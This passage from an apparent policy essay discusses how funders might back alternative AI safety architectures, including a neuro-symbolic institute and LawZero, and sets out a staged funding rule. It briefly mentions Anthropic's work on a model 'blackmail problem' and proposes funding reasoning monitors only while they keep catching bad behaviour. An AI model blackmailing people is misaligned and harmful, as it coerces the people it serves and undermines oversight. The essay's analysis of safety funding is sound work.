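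The money is for settings where a failure could injure people, such as transport. Carchidi wants AI systems in these settings to come with performance guarantees, as aircraft do, and dismisses talk about superintelligence. The institute could therefore succeed completely without making the most capable AI systems safe, although better methods for combining rules and neural networks might help with both goals.

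Critics might object that an immature research programme should not take resources from machine learning. Carchidi replies that it hardly needs to, because private companies already spend so much on machine learning. In the energy argument's terms, *k* would be close to zero. That is plausible for private money, but the proposed institute would cost $60 million to $80 million more than such institutes usually get, which implies a normal grant of about $20 million. If the National Science Foundation had to fund it from its existing budget, one neuro-symbolic institute would replace four or five ordinary ones.

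The proposal also names the technology to support. Carchidi's working group on how to evaluate these systems would favour researchers who avoid relying too heavily on data, before anyone knows whether that approach provides better guarantees. A funder could instead offer the same money to any team that could guarantee a system's performance in a task such as air traffic control, including teams that use neural networks.

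### People are scarcer than money

Even when budgets grow, projects compete for researchers, because a researcher who joins one has to leave or turn down another. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that LawZero now had government funding, but that it and similar groups lacked "time, and people like you".

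Bengio was recruiting for his own organisation, but he conceded that company researchers have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best argument for staying. Anthropic's work on the blackmail problem supports that argument, because it depended on access to the model's training. Researchers who stay can also speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, senior colleagues who remained endorsed it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

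Whether a researcher should leave a company for LawZero depends partly on who would take over the job. Suppose the researcher's safety work is worth 10 units a year at the company and would be worth 7 at LawZero. If the replacement's work is worth 8, the move loses 2 units at the company and gains 7 at LawZero. If the company doesn't fill the post, the move loses 10 and gains 7. People with rare knowledge of unreleased models may therefore do more good where they are, while someone whose work mainly makes a product more pleasant to use has much less reason to stay.

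Some researchers join independent evaluators instead of working for an AI company or on an alternative architecture. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Independent evaluators are useful whichever architecture wins, provided they can adapt their tests.

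Alternatives also differ in how many people could work on them soon. LawZero's Predictor is a neural network, so an engineer from a frontier company could contribute almost immediately. A funder of neuro-symbolic systems or machine-checked proofs would have fewer people to recruit and might do better to start with training grants. Otherwise, much of the new money could go to higher pay for the same few specialists, as Popp found in energy research.

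### A staged rule for funding

The US military rates technologies on nine readiness levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, 4 to 6 cover testing in increasingly realistic conditions, and 7 to 9 cover prototypes and actual use. Carchidi cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who argues that generative AI largely skipped the middle levels before its public release. If Cummings is right, today's models are existing but unproven technology, and a funder should not exempt them from tests that it demands of their rivals.

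A funder could adapt the scale to AI architectures as follows. The thresholds are a suggestion, and no programme has tried them.

| Stage | Evidence that releases the next payment | What stops the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Outsiders reproduce the method on a small system | An essential step is still missing at the deadline |
| Growth | Performance and safety both improve over at least three sizes of system | Safety gets worse as the system grows |
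| Trial | The system beats existing safeguards in tests designed by outsiders | It has a serious fault that the team cannot repair, or a mainstream tool does the job as well |
| Limited use | Harm stays below an agreed limit as the operator slowly expands use | A serious incident, or monitoring that no longer works |

At the first stage, LawZero would still need a working method for separating facts from claims. At the second stage, the funder would judge the Predictor by how quickly it improves. The trial could test the Predictor as a guardrail for an existing AI agent.

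Most of the money stays unspent until there is a reason to spend it. If ten designs get £2 million each, four of them get a further £10 million each, and one of those gets £60 million for a trial, the programme costs £120 million. Taking all ten through every stage would cost £720 million.

Neither the developer nor a company that sells the rival technology should judge the developer's progress. The July FRONTIER text bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and the same rule would be sensible here. A panel could include one specialist who believes in the design and one who doubts it, with a body such as the AI Security Institute running the tests. The funder would make the final decision but publish its reasons whenever it overruled the panel. It should also set the thresholds before the first payment, because after spending £60 million it will be tempted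 to lower them.

Stopping too easily is also a danger, as it was for Cowan's planner and the Navy's sodium reactor. A panel should therefore say whether the idea failed or only a component. If only a component failed, the funder could keep a few researchers on the problem and state what would justify a second attempt, such as a new material or much cheaper computing.

The same rule could apply to existing safety techniques. A grant for monitoring models' written reasoning, for example, might continue only if the monitor still caught an agreed share of bad behaviour in each new generation.

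Four stages of 18 months each would take six years, which may be too slow. A funder could save time by preparing each stage before the previous one ends, though some of that preparation would be wasted when a design fails. But it should not shorten the period of limited use to meet a deadline, because some dangers appear only during that period.
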